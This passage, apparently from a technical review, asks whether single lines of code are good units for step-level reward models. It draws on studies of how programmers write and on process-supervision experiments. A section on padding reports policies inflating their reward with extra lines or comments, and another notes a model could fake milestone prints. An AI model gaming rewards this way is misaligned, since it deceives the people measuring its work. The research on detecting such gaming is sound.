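Some errors in an unfinished program can't be fixed by the code that follows. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) gives an unfinished C function that requests memory and, without checking that the request succeeded, stores 16 divided by `num` there. If the request failed, the program writes through an invalid address, and if `num` is 0, it divides by zero. Later code can't repair either fault because it would run after the fault had happened. The paper's tool treats the unwritten parts as holes and uses an automatic solver to check whether any way of filling them satisfies the safety rules. When the solver can't decide, the tool can either reject the token or let the model continue and check again later.

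These checks are an exception to the claim that nobody can judge a line before the program is finished. A line that fails one is a bad step, and it could be labeled as bad as soon as it appears. But the checks cover only the rules of the language, such as types, memory and division by zero. Both mixed binary searches obey Python's typing rules, and the one that returns 1 never crashes either. In the TypeScript experiments of Mündler and colleagues, syntax errors accounted for only 3.5% of the programs that failed functionally, so a checker that tested only syntax would have missed nearly all of them.

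A checker can test more than the rules of the language only if the program text contains the specification. In Dafny, a language built for this, programmers write Hoare's preconditions and loop invariants into the code, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. A loop's invariant comes before its body, so the verifier can check it against the lines above before the body is written. If the invariant is that every value from position `hi` onward is at least x, the proof fails at that point for `hi = len(a) - 1`, and the line gets a label that later code won't change. VerMCTS, a search method for generating verified programs, runs a verifier on partial programs as a language model extends them, and steers the search away from those that fail. It needs a formal specification, and the model still has to come up with the invariants.

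## The order in which people and models write programs

Dijkstra advised programmers to choose a loop's invariant first and the lines above the loop afterwards. A programmer who does this thinks of the program in a different order from the one on the page. The psychologist Green (1989), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Notations*, distinguishes the generative order, in which instructions come to mind, from the final text order, which a reader sees. The computer runs the lines in yet another order, skipping some and repeating others.

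Green's example comes from Robert Rist, who studied programmers at Yale. An expert who has to average some numbers might start from the line that outputs the average, ask what that line needs, and work backwards. In Python the finished program could look like this:

```python
total = 0
count = 0
for value in values:
    total = total + value
    count = count + 1
average = total / count
print(average)
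```

| Line | Place in the text | Place in the expert's thinking | When it runs, given three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` and `count = 0` | 1 and 2 | Not in Rist's sequence | Once each, at the start |
| `for value in values:` | 3 | 4 and 5 (read numbers, loop) | Before each number |
| `total = total + value` and `count = count + 1` | 4 and 5 | 3 | Three times each, in alternation |
| `average = total / count` | 6 | 2 | Once |
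| `print(average)` | 7 | 1 | Once, at the end |

The first line, `total = 0`, only makes sense because of the decision to keep a running sum, which this expert reaches at the third stage. A PRM that scores each line as it appears has to score `total = 0` before the program shows what the total is for. Written mathematics also hides the search that produced it, but each line of a finished proof is justified by earlier lines, while the reason for `total = 0` comes later in the program.

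The order in which lines run also depends on the input. When the correct binary search from the previous section searches for 5 in [1, 3], the line `hi = mid` never runs, so a test with that input gives no evidence about it. When the program searches for 2 in the same list, that line runs once and the line that computes the middle runs twice.

### How programmers write

*Focus and Learning in Program Design* (Rist, 1986) followed seven students in the early weeks of a Pascal course at Yale, recording about 50 hours of their work as they wrote 30 programs. Top-down design, in which the programmer lays out the whole program and then fills in the parts, appeared only late in the study. Before that, each student picked one goal, wrote code for it, and came across further goals on the way. On the first program with a loop, five of the seven wrote the line that reads a number, then noticed that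 the program had to read many numbers, and went back to put a loop above the line.

An input of 99999 was supposed to end this loop, but students often added the 99999 to the sum before stopping. Some fixed this by putting a test before the addition, and others by subtracting 99999 from the sum after the loop. Rist also lists a variant that makes the correction at the start of the program, by setting the sum to −99999. That program prints the right total, but almost any judge who saw only its opening line would mark the line wrong.

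Rist classifies the same added code as a design improvement if the student is still working on the goal it serves, and as a bug fix if the student has moved on. This complicates step labels, because the program has the same gap in both cases.

The order changed as students learned. One exercise was to calculate an electricity bill with a rate of 9 cents for the first 350 units and 5 cents for the next 275. Students who were still working out the formula put the 5-cent rate first and wrote `(kwh - 350) * .05 + 350 * .09`. The final, expert form puts the 9-cent rate first, as the problem does. So the text follows the programmer's thinking more closely when the programmer already knows the solution, and lines probably make better steps on routine programs than on hard ones.

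Researchers differ in how they describe the way experts write programs. Green quotes Rist's view that experts pick the most important part of the processing and build the program around it. *Learning and Teaching Programming*, a review, describes experts as breaking a program down from the top, breadth-first (settling one level of detail before starting the next), using stock solutions. Green suggests that both may be right, if experts plan the program as a whole from the top but write the details in roughly the reverse order. Neither account describes experts as writing lines in order from the top of the file to the bottom.

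Green also describes a system meant to let programmers who had trouble writing or typing dictate Pascal. The speech recogniser worked reasonably well, but it needed the program to be grammatical at every moment, so speakers had to dictate from start to finish. They had to either work out the whole program in advance, which overloads memory, or commit to decisions too early. Hardly anyone can dictate a program in this order without leaving something out, and the project failed.

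Davies (1992), in *Restricting Manipulations Within a Device Space*, measured how being unable to return to earlier lines affects the number of errors programmers make. Ten professionals who used Pascal every day and ten second-year students wrote a short program to process bank transactions. In one condition they used a normal editor. In the other, they could change the current line but could not return to it after pressing the return key, and Davies asked them to check each line before moving on. The professionals left an average of 4 errors with the normal editor and 15 with the restricted one. The students left 12 with the restricted editor, only slightly more than with the normal one.

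Most of the professionals' additional errors concerned the program's flow or the places where different structures meet, such as setting a starting value inside a loop instead of before it. Checking each line before moving on did not prevent these errors, and a line-by-line judge would have much the same difficulty catching them. The groups were small and the programs took at most 15 minutes, so the exact averages don't deserve much weight. But being unable to go back hurt the skilled writers most in this experiment, and an ordinary language model has the same restriction because it only appends text.

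### Plans spread over distant lines

Davies explains the professionals' habits through plans. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich describe plans as generic program fragments that carry out a stock sequence of actions, such as keeping a running total. They argue that expert programmers know many plans and the conventions for combining them. The averaging program contains one plan for the sum and another for the count, and the lines of the two plans alternate.

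In a separate task, Davies recorded keystrokes while the same twenty people wrote an averaging program. The professionals jumped between lines of different plans more often than the students, who mostly moved within one plan. When participants had to repeat random digits aloud as they worked, the students' errors more than doubled, while the professionals' barely changed. Davies concludes that experts use the screen as their memory, writing down fragments and coming back to them.

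A single plan can also be spread across several lines that already exist. Green reproduces a fragment from a 1987 study he published with Bellamy and Parker, in which a professional wrote a short program in Prolog, a language based on logical rules. The programmer first wrote the code that filters the input, then, after a pause, inserted the counting code in small pieces into the rules already written. The counting code was probably one thought, but it has no line of its own. The fragment comes from one programmer, and Green mentions that Prolog specialists dispute whether such units exist, but the pause is hard to explain otherwise.

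Scattered plans also cause trouble for people reading a finished program. For *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) filmed six professional programmers thinking aloud as they modified a Fortran program of about 300 lines that managed a small database of personnel records. The programmers had to add a command to restore a record the user had deleted. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

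One of them used the existing delete routine as a model and came to the line `NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1`. The documentation described `NCHNGE` as the number of changes to the database. He wondered aloud whether restoring a record was a change, supposed that it was, and copied the line. The program used this count only to decide whether to write out the database again at the end of a session. Restoring a record undoes a change, so his routine should have subtracted 1. The line that showed this was in another routine, which he wasn't looking at. His version gave correct results but wrote out the database more often than necessary, so testing only the output would not have caught the mistake.

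Another line in the delete routine, `IREC = 0`, visibly puzzled four of the six programmers. One traced the variable through the program until he found that the line stops the next command's search from taking a shortcut. A more experienced programmer immediately gave a plausible but wrong explanation. Letovsky and Soloway report that readers generally prefer to guess from whatever is nearby rather than suspend judgement on such a line or look ahead.

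This problem could affect human step labels as well as automatic ones. A labeller who marks lines in order works from the same local evidence and would probably have approved the copied line. Letovsky and Soloway recommend documentation that records what a variable is for as well as what it contains. Such a comment would give a judge of unfinished code some of the information that a written invariant provides.

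### Models that write from left to right

Most code models are autoregressive, meaning they produce a program one token at a time, each conditioned on the text so far. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025), which presents an alternative, treats this as a basic limit on out-of-order edits and on tasks that need a plan for the whole program. But token order doesn't show when the model settled on an algorithm. Reasoning models first work through a problem in ordinary text and may choose binary search, for example, before writing any code, so some experiments score that text instead of the program.

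*JumpCoder* (2024) gives an autoregressive model a limited way to go back and add code. Each time the model writes a new line, a second, gap-filling model tries inserting a line before each of the k most critical lines so far. The system adds the best insertion if it judges that one helps, and otherwise carries on without any. This check matters because unnecessary insertions made the code worse.

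If a model writing the averaging program forgets `count = 0` and goes on to write `count = count + 1`, the program needs a line above the current one, much as the Yale students needed a loop above their reading line. Process supervision has difficulty with such omissions because it can only label lines that exist. The label "wrong" would go on `count = count + 1`, even though that line needs no change.

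### Whether lines mark decisions

The best argument for lines comes from a model's uncertainty about what to write next. Researchers usually measure this by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$. If the model is certain of the next token, H is 0, and if two tokens are equally likely, H is 1. *AdaDec* (2025) reports an experiment that fed models the reference solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems, one token at a time. Where entropy was higher, the right next token tended to rank lower among the model's candidates. The method built on this finding pauses at uncertain tokens and ranks the candidates again. *Hot or Cold?* (2023) also treats tokens differently, by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, as the code goes on.

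These measurements matter for step labels because a policy's chance of success is the probability-weighted average of its chances after each possible next token. If one token has probability 1, the chance is the same before and after it. Sampled labels can therefore change only where the policy has a real choice, and sampling completions anywhere else is wasteful. If uncertainty is concentrated at the start of lines, where a model picks between, say, a loop and a `return`, and the rest of the line mostly follows from that choice, then a score at the end of each line would capture nearly every decision with little sampling.

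The binary search doesn't fit this pattern, at least for a policy that has learned both correct versions and assigns them equal probability. Such a policy would write `hi = len(a)` with near certainty. The next token, which either ends the line or begins `- 1`, would have one bit of entropy. The middle of the following line holds another critical choice, between `<` and `<=`, but that choice should be certain by then because only one of them matches the third line.

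The uncertain choice in the third line is also harmless, since either ending can lead to a correct program. Conversely, a model can write a bug confidently. Entropy can show where a policy makes a choice, which is useful for deciding where to sample, but not whether the choice was good or whether a judge could tell.

### Models that fill in a blank program

Masked diffusion models don't have to write from left to right. As *Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation* (2026) describes them, they start with every token blank, predict all the blanks at once, keep some of the predictions, and repeat. They can keep several tokens in each pass, anywhere in the program. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that developers also fill gaps, revise earlier code in light of later code, and write independent blocks in parallel.

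Filling several blanks in one pass is accurate only if the tokens are nearly independent, given what is already there. Suppose a model has three places left to fill in the binary search: the end of the third line (`len(a)` or `len(a) - 1`), the comparison (`<` or `<=`) and the last update of `hi` (`mid` or `mid - 1`). Suppose also that it gives each of the two correct programs a probability of one half. If it fills all three places at once, it chooses each one independently of the others. All eight combinations are then equally likely, but only two are correct, so the program has a bug three quarters of the time.

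If the model fills in the loop first, the loop determines the third line. A judge could then label `hi = len(a) - 1` as soon as it appeared. A diffusion model could follow Dijkstra's advice this way without writing down an invariant.

Diffusion models don't necessarily use this freedom. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) examined programs that masked diffusion models wrote under the usual strategy, which keeps the predictions the model is most confident about. The algorithms were close to those the same models produced when forced to write strictly from left to right. Text order might suit code better than the studies of programmers suggest. The strategy might also explain the result, since a poor choice of which blanks to fill can push the model back towards writing from left to right.

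*A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that DiffuCoder, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model for code built by Gong and colleagues, fills in tokens in a more flexible order at higher temperatures. This doesn't contradict the other result, because a model could fill in tokens in an unusual order and still arrive at the same algorithm.

Whatever order these models prefer, the usual methods of process supervision don't transfer to them directly. A half-finished program from a diffusion model has blanks scattered through it, so it isn't a prefix of the finished program. It is more like the programs with typed holes that Hazel can check. A scorer would have to learn to judge programs with gaps, and sampled labels would have to come from a policy that can fill those gaps.

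### Credit in running order

The advantage of running order over the order of thought is that a computer can record it. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) used running order to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. For each task, the model wrote a script to load data, train a machine-learning model and make predictions for a test set.

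If the score on the test set is the only reward, a script that crashes while loading the data gets the same reward as one that does everything correctly but saves its answers in the wrong place. The group therefore had a frozen copy of Qwen insert print statements into each script that reported milestones such as importing libraries, loading data, building the model, training it and running it on the test set. They then searched the script's output for these messages. A complete failure received −10, and each message found added 0.1. A script that ran without error and produced a valid submission received its actual score on the task, generally between −1 and 1.

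If the additions start from −10, a script that passes all five milestones and then crashes earns about −9.5. The partial credit is much smaller than the reward for a valid submission, but it distinguishes between failures. In three example tasks, average scores (excluding the partial credit) rose faster and levelled off sooner when the group trained with partial credit. Without it, training runs more often failed to produce any valid solution. The group's full method, which included two other changes, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. That comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the group chose tasks on which it could already produce a valid script and reported its best score among 128 samples.

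The group did not let the model being trained insert the print statements, because it could otherwise earn partial credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything. But even a genuine message shows only that the script reached a certain point. A script that loads the wrong column still prints "loaded data". The credit also arrives only after the whole script is written, so it is a finer kind of outcome supervision, based on how far the run got. It can't locate an error that doesn't stop the script.

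The milestones follow the order of the text fairly well in short data-science scripts, which mostly run from top to bottom. In a larger program, a function near the top of the file may run last or never, so a message inside it would appear last or not at all.

### Natural units and rewarded ones

The units programmers think in, such as plans, may be bad places to put labels, so these studies don't settle which steps to reward. In Rist's example, the expert starts with the line that prints the average. A judge could confirm only that the task asks for this line, since everything that might go wrong comes later. The counting code in the Prolog program may have been a single thought, but a scorer that reads the text in order would get it in pieces.

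However, an unnatural unit may work well enough. A policy can continue a program from any point, even the middle of a line, so labels estimated by sampling completions don't need steps that mean anything to a person. Training can also change how a model writes. Lightman's group trained its model to put each step on its own line, and a code model could similarly be trained to write in whatever units are easiest to judge.

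Participants in the studies of programmers also got no feedback, while they worked, on whether a line, a plan or a function was right, so the results can't show which kind of feedback would have helped them.

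## Experiments that score code line by line

Several groups have given language models step-by-step feedback on code, and most started by treating each line as a step. Lines are convenient because a newline marks where each one ends, so a script can split a program into steps without a parser for the language, even if the program contains a syntax error. In Python, a line also usually holds one statement.

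### Choosing among finished programs

In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Wang and colleagues call their labelling method MiPS, for model-induced process supervision. PaLM 2-S, a Google model, wrote 32 programs for each of 384 beginner exercises from MBPP, then wrote 32 completions from the end of each line. A line's label is the share of those completions that pass the tests. The programs averaged seven lines, so the labelling took more than two million completions.

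The group trained a PRM on these labels and an ORM on finished programs, giving the ORM extra programs to make up for having fewer labels. Both then chose among sampled programs for 500 other exercises. When each program was scored by its highest-scoring line, the PRM beat the ORM by 0.92 percentage points, or four to five exercises. The same method gained 4.16 points on the MATH problems.

The gain on code depends on which lines count. Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds up evidence from all the lines. If line $i$ has the score $p_i$, the program gets

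$$\text{score} = \sum_i \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A line with a score of 0.5 adds nothing, a higher score adds to the total and a lower one subtracts from it. They applied a PRM trained on PaLM 2-S programs to programs by three models, first with all the lines and then with only the last three:

| Programs written by | No selection | ORM | PRM, all lines | PRM, last three lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
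| PaLM 2-S | 41.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| PaLM 2-L | 42.4% | 56.6% | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.2% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

When the PRM scored every line, it did worse than the ORM for two of the three models and tied for the third. On GSM8K, scoring every step with the same rule beat the ORM for all three. Wang and colleagues think labels on early steps are noisier because it is hard to predict from the start of a solution whether it will succeed. That fits the binary search example, where a reader can't judge `hi = len(a) - 1` until the loop appears.

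The rule may also be partly to blame, because it favours longer programs. Under it, seven lines that each score 0.6 get a total of 2.8 and twelve get 4.9, although the PRM scores every line the same. Counting only the last three lines removes both the noisy openings and the advantage of length, so the table can't separate the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues also found that the PRM's score for the last line alone worked better than the ORM's score for choosing between candidate programs. Both scores cover the complete program, so some of the PRM's benefit came from training on many unfinished programs and would remain even without line-by-line scoring at selection time.

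### Line scores in reinforcement learning

Dai and colleagues gave lines a larger role by using line scores to train the policy itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning for code, the policy writes a program, gets a reward of 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and becomes more likely to write programs like the rewarded ones. If every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards don't show which came closest, and line scores are meant to fill this gap. Dai and colleagues don't use line scores to catch bad reasoning behind a right answer, a main purpose of process supervision in mathematics, because they consider wrong code unlikely to pass several tests.

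Their labels need up to 20 completions per prefix, so labelling every line of a 17-line program could take 340 completions. The group therefore uses binary search to find the first bad line. In their five-line example, the search first tries the prefix ending at line 3, and a completion passes, so lines 1 to 3 are correct. It then tries the prefix ending at line 4, and every completion fails, so lines 4 and 5 are incorrect. A 17-line program needs at most five checks, or 100 completions.

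Because these labels depend on the policy, Dai and colleagues collected programs from four stages of an earlier training run. They then trained a PRM to predict the labels, +1 for correct and −1 for incorrect, and used it in two ways.

One way to use line scores is to add them as an extra reward at the end of each line. The policy's total reward is the test result plus the line scores multiplied by a weight of 0.25 if the program fails its tests or 0.025 if it passes. The line scores therefore matter mainly when the tests give no reward. Finding the ends of lines took some work with Qwen2.5-7B, because this model often writes a newline and the punctuation before it as one token. The researchers gave rewards only at the 50 most common tokens that contain a newline.

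The PRM can also serve as the starting point for the value function. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model that predicts at each token how much reward the program will eventually earn. In simplified form, the credit for a piece of text is

$$r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is any reward given at that point and $V$ is the prediction before and after the text. If the prediction is 0.5 before a line and 0.9 after it, the line earns 0.4 without any test having run. But the credit is only as good as the predictions, and Dai and colleagues expected a PRM to give training a better start because its labels already forecast whether the policy will succeed. Here nobody has to decide whether `hi = len(a) - 1` is right. The line only needs a forecast, and a forecast can change when the loop appears.

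The group trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and ByteDance's in-house Doubao-Lite. These are their pass@1 results:

| Model | Use of line scores | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 73.8% | 62.4% | 27.5% |
| | Value function | 75.4% | 63.1% | 29.6% |
| | Reward | 76.0% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
| | Both | 74.3% | 65.4% | 30.1% |
| Doubao-Lite | None | 65.1% | 61.9% | 28.2% |
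| | Value function | 69.8% | 63.3% | 28.2% |
| | Reward | 70.0% | 62.1% | 28.9% |
| | Both | 70.9% | 63.8% | 29.8% |

Using line scores in both ways beat using none in all six comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.5 points, which is less than one problem on HumanEval, to 5.8 points. With line scores, Doubao-Lite also solved nearly 4% more of its training problems when given 30 tries at each, which suggests they helped it find solutions it would otherwise have missed.

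For Qwen on LiveCodeBench, the value function alone accounts for 2.1 of the 2.6 points gained. I'm not sure how much of that comes from the line labels. The PRM is the earlier run's value model with further training, so the new run started with a value function that had already been through a full round of training. The comparison has no run that starts from the old value model without the line labels, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the earlier training.

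The choice of training data for the PRM also mattered a great deal. Dai and colleagues tried four selections for Doubao-Lite and compared them on LiveCodeBench:

| Answers used to train the PRM | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| All | 26.9% |
| All except those to problems where no answer could be rescued | 27.8% |
| Only those to problems with mixed results | 26.9% |
| Only those that failed but had a correct prefix | 29.8% |

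Without any PRM, Doubao-Lite scored 28.2%, so three of the four selections made it worse. The selection that helped contains only answers whose label changes partway through. This makes sense because when every line of an answer has the same label, the labels give no more information than a test result copied onto each line. The group made this comparison on a benchmark it also used for its main results, so 29.8% may be slightly optimistic.

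### Where the first bad line falls

One of Dai and colleagues' examples shows how these labels can go wrong. The task is to find the shortest lowercase string that doesn't occur inside any password on a given list, taking the first in alphabetical order if several qualify. The policy's program reads the list, correctly defines a helper function that checks whether one string contains another, and then begins its main function:

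```python
def generate_strong_password():
    password = "a"
```

Binary search puts the first bad line at `def generate_strong_password():`. This line only names a function, and any correct body could follow it. The label means that at least one of 20 completions starting from the previous line passed, and none of the 20 starting from this line did. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time from both lines, there is a 23% chance of getting this result by chance alone.

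The real mistake comes a little later, when the program calls its helper with the two strings in the wrong order. It checks whether the candidate contains a listed password instead of whether a listed password contains the candidate. The trained PRM scored the function's opening line 0.87, `password = "a"` 0.93, and the faulty call −0.69. The PRM therefore located the error better than the kind of label it had learned from. A model trained on many noisy labels can average out some of their errors, although one example doesn't show how often this happens.

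The PRM's low score still depends on what the policy usually writes next, because the call would be correct as written if a later line redefined the helper.

### Padding with lines and comments

Dai and colleagues found that when they used the PRM's score for each line directly as a reward, the policy could increase its total reward by writing extra lines with positive scores.

A 40-line program that fails its tests might have 30 lines that score 0.9, followed by ten that score −0.7. The scores add up to 20, and multiplying by the 0.25 weight for a failed program gives a reward of 5. A correct ten-line program whose lines all score 0.9 earns 1 from the tests and about 0.2 from its lines. The policy would earn about four times as much by writing the long program that fails.

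To prevent this, the group divides each line's score by the number of lines in the answer. For an answer with $T$ lines, line $m$ earns

$$\frac{1}{T}\, f(s_m)$$

where $f(s_m)$ is the PRM's score for the prefix that ends at line $m$. The line scores then add up to their average, and the failing 40-line program earns 0.125 from them instead of 5.

Models could still pad their answers with comments, which are easier to write than correct code. A comment can't break a program, so a prefix that could be completed correctly before the comment still can be after it, and the comment gets a positive label. Dai and colleagues therefore label comments 0. In their example, they also give a 0 to the sentence that introduces the code. Between 16% and 19% of the lines in their training data got this label.

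These repairs shrink the incentive but don't remove it. Suppose a ten-line program has five lines that score 1 followed by five that score −1, for an average of 0. Adding ten harmless lines that each score 1, such as unused variables, raises the average to 0.5. Comments can also help when the average is negative, since adding ten comments to ten lines that each score −1 raises the average from −1 to −0.5. With the weight of 0.25, either trick adds 0.125, which is small beside the reward of 1 for passing the tests.

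This is a good reason to base rewards mainly on test results. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, likewise advises using process rewards only to supplement sparse test results, and keeping them consistent with those results.

Rewarding changes in the score would remove the incentive altogether. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) does this for reasoning steps. If $A_i$ is the estimated chance of a correct answer after step $i$, the step earns $A_i - A_{i-1}$, and the total over $k$ steps is

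$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (A_i - A_{i-1}) = A_k - A_0$$

The total depends only on the first and last estimates, so a step that doesn't change the estimate gets no reward. But many useful steps leave it unchanged, so most rewards are zero. To compensate, the method gives such a step a reduced share of the next large change if one follows soon enough.

Padding also occurs outside code. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded each sentence of a model's reasoning that was faithful to the source text, and the model began to produce sentences that were correct but added no information. To detect this, the method now compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one. That check would probably suit code less well, because good programs often contain nearly identical lines.

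Comments pose a problem specific to code. A comment that states a loop's invariant is useful to a judge, but a neutral label gives the policy no reason to write it.

### Changing one line of a working program

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels lines automatically by altering programs that already work, rather than by sampling. A teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrites one line or block of a reference solution, either changing what it does (a mutation) or trying to keep its function the same (a refactoring). The researchers then run the altered piece with the rest of the solution and label it good if the program passes all its tests and bad otherwise. They label all the original lines good.

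Ye and colleagues mention an earlier system, *Let's Reward Step by Step* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), that trained a reward model by altering operators in a program's syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. An example would be changing `<` to `<=` in the binary search.

These labels have a different meaning from the ones that Dai and colleagues use. Let $s$ be a prefix that ends with the altered piece and $r$ the rest of the reference solution:

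| Label | When the prefix counts as good |
|---|---|
| Completable | $s \circ c$ passes for at least one possible continuation $c$ |
| Sampled, as in Dai and colleagues | $s \circ c$ passes for at least one of 20 continuations written by the policy |
| Mutation | $s \circ r$ passes |

If the program passes the tests with $r$, the prefix can be completed into a program that passes them. But if it fails with $r$, some other continuation might still work. Suppose the reference is the binary search that loops while `lo < hi`, and the teacher changes `hi = len(a)` to `hi = len(a) - 1`. The program then returns 1 for [1, 3] and x = 5, so the new line gets a bad label. The same line would have got a good label if the reference had been the other correct version, which contains it.

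Mutation labels do have advantages. They take one run of the tests instead of up to 20 completions, and they don't depend on how good the policy is. They also don't require anyone to decide which invariant a line should establish, since the reference solution determines that.

The scorer has to rate the altered line from the prefix alone, without the rest of the reference solution. In the binary search, the prefix doesn't reveal which loop the reference uses. In the first version of their study, Ye and colleagues tested a line-level scorer on 1,119 labelled lines. It correctly classified 84% of the good lines and 65% of the bad ones. If some labels depend on code the scorer isn't given, no amount of training could remove all of its errors.

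In that first version, the group also found that the MBPP tests were too weak for this purpose, because some altered lines contained errors and still passed. They had a model write additional tests. The errors that passed are a problem for Dai and colleagues' view that wrong code rarely passes, at least on MBPP.

### Lines compared with blocks

The final version of the study compares lines with larger units. Ye and colleagues trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Coder on APPS+, an improved version of APPS, and tested it on about a quarter of the set's 7,413 problems. They used both PPO, with a reward model that scores steps, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of alternatives, making the good version of a piece of code more likely and the bad version less likely.

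| Training | Unit | All test problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | None | 29.1% | 4.0% |
| StepCoder, outcome supervision only | Whole program | 36.1% | 8.6% |
| PPO | Line | 35.2% | 8.0% |
| DPO | Line | 36.7% | 8.4% |
| DPO | Block | 38.8% | 11.8% |

PPO with line scores did slightly worse than StepCoder, the best method that used only outcomes. StepCoder's figures come from its own paper because its training code isn't public, so small differences between it and the other rows don't mean much. The two DPO rows make a better comparison, since they share a model, a training method and a source of problems. There, blocks beat lines by 2.1 points overall and by 3.4 points on competition problems.

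Ye and colleagues give two reasons why lines work poorly as units. Many lines aren't critical to a program and interfere with training the reward model. Lines late in a program also follow a long prefix, which makes it harder for the reward model to learn how to distribute rewards. The binary search suggests a third reason. Switching between its two correct versions takes three coordinated changes, so a teacher that may change only one line can't do it. If a block contains all three lines, the teacher can rewrite them together and the program still passes. Larger units therefore let more correct alternatives count as correct.

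The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of unit size, because changing the size also changes the number of training pairs and the kinds of errors in them. The group also didn't try PPO with blocks.

The first version of the study used a much smaller model, CodeT5+. The line-by-line method raised its pass@1 on 100 MBPP problems from 18.0% to 18.7%, while the simplest outcome reward model reached 20.1%. With 80 samples per problem, however, the line-by-line method solved 63.8% of the problems, compared with 57.9% for that outcome reward model and 60.3% for the original model.

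### Edited lines in program repair

The best result for lines comes from program repair, in which a model writes a patch, a list of lines to delete from and add to existing code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BoostAPR*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to fix bugs in real Python projects. One reward model scores the whole patch. Another divides that score among the patch's edits, treating each unbroken run of added or deleted lines as a unit. If the second model gives run $\ell$ the score $s_\ell$, the run's share is

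$$w_\ell = \frac{\exp(s_\ell/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the reward concentrates on the highest-scoring runs. The shares always add up to 1, so extra lines can only change how the reward is divided, and padding can't increase the total.

The second model also reads the finished patch, including the code around each edit, so it doesn't have to predict later code. It therefore distributes an outcome reward, much as in the data-science experiment with print statements, and avoids most of the problems with unfinished programs.

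Its labels are still imperfect. Li and colleagues count every edit in a successful patch as good. If a patch fails, they use the error trace, which lists the calls that led to the failure, and count the edits on that path as bad. A trace shows where a program stopped, but the mistake may be elsewhere, as in the binary search that crashed at a correct line. Human checkers agreed with 82% of the labels that came directly from traces and 64% of those from a rougher rule based on functions.

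The group tested several ways to divide the reward, using 500 Python bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 835 Java bugs from Defects4J. The model had been trained only on Python.

| How the reward is divided | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Evenly over tokens | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| By hunk (a group of nearby changes) | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| By statement | 40.3% | 22.1% |
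| By run of edited lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

Splitting the reward among groups of consecutive lines gained 2.4 points on the Python bugs over not splitting it, and the results were consistent across three training runs. The advantage over splitting by statements was only 0.4 points on Python, or two bugs, which is within the variation between runs, but it was 2.7 points on Java. Li and colleagues attribute the strong results for lines to robustness. Splitting code into statements requires a parser for each language, with a cruder fallback when none is available, while splitting by lines works on any patch, even a malformed one. They explicitly don't claim that lines are always the best units of meaning.

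### Long programs and the missing comparison

The programs in these experiments were short, averaging seven lines in MiPS and 16 or 17 in the study by Dai and colleagues. One complaint about lines therefore does not apply to them, namely that lines break a program into hundreds of steps, which would make labelling expensive and each label nearly worthless.

Dai and colleagues compared models trained with and without a process reward model (PRM) that scores each line. The PRM gave consistent gains on answers of more than 100 tokens, but its effect on shorter answers was neutral or slightly negative. Their Qwen training data averaged about 10.6 tokens per line, so 100 tokens is nine or ten lines. They suggest that policies already explore short problems well, and that on these the PRM acts like a biased outcome reward model. On longer answers, the test result comes later, so scores along the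 way are more useful.

The number of checks needed to label a program also grows slowly with its length. A binary search would need about ten checks for a program of 1,000 lines, compared with five for one of 17 lines, though each completion would be longer. So I don't think the number of lines is a strong objection to scoring line by line. But the scores may not stay accurate over a long program, given Ye and colleagues' trouble with long prefixes.

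Long answers don't always come from hard problems. On LiveCodeBench, training with line scores raised the share of easy problems Qwen solved from 60.9% to 66.3%, and of medium problems from 13.7% to 15.3%. Doubao-Lite improved from 7.2% to 12.0% on medium problems but did slightly worse on easy ones. Neither model solved more than 3% of the hard problems with any form of training.

The more serious limitation is that Dai and colleagues compare line scores only with having no step scores. Their results are decent evidence that feedback partway through a program helps, but they can't show that lines are the right places for it. A score at the end of each block, or after every ten tokens, might help as much or more. A fair test would use the same policy, problems and number of completions, and change only where the scores go. For writing new programs, Ye and colleagues' comparison of lines and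 blocks comes closest to such a test, and it favours blocks.

Outside groups would find this test hard to run. Dai and colleagues used in-house training data, and one of their two models was also in-house. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (October 2026) needed a step-level reward model for code and identified two, but neither had all three of released weights, a declared licence and evidence of step-level scoring on function completion. Anyone comparing lines with other units would probably have to produce the labels and train the scorers first.

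## Experiments that score plan steps

Many models reason in ordinary language before they write a program, and several groups treat the steps of that reasoning as the units to label. For the binary search, such a plan might be:

1. The list is sorted, so comparing x with a middle value rules out about half of the remaining positions.
2. Keep a range of positions that could still be the answer. At the start, the range includes the position just past the end of the list, in case every value is smaller than x.
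3. Halve the range until one position is left, and return it.

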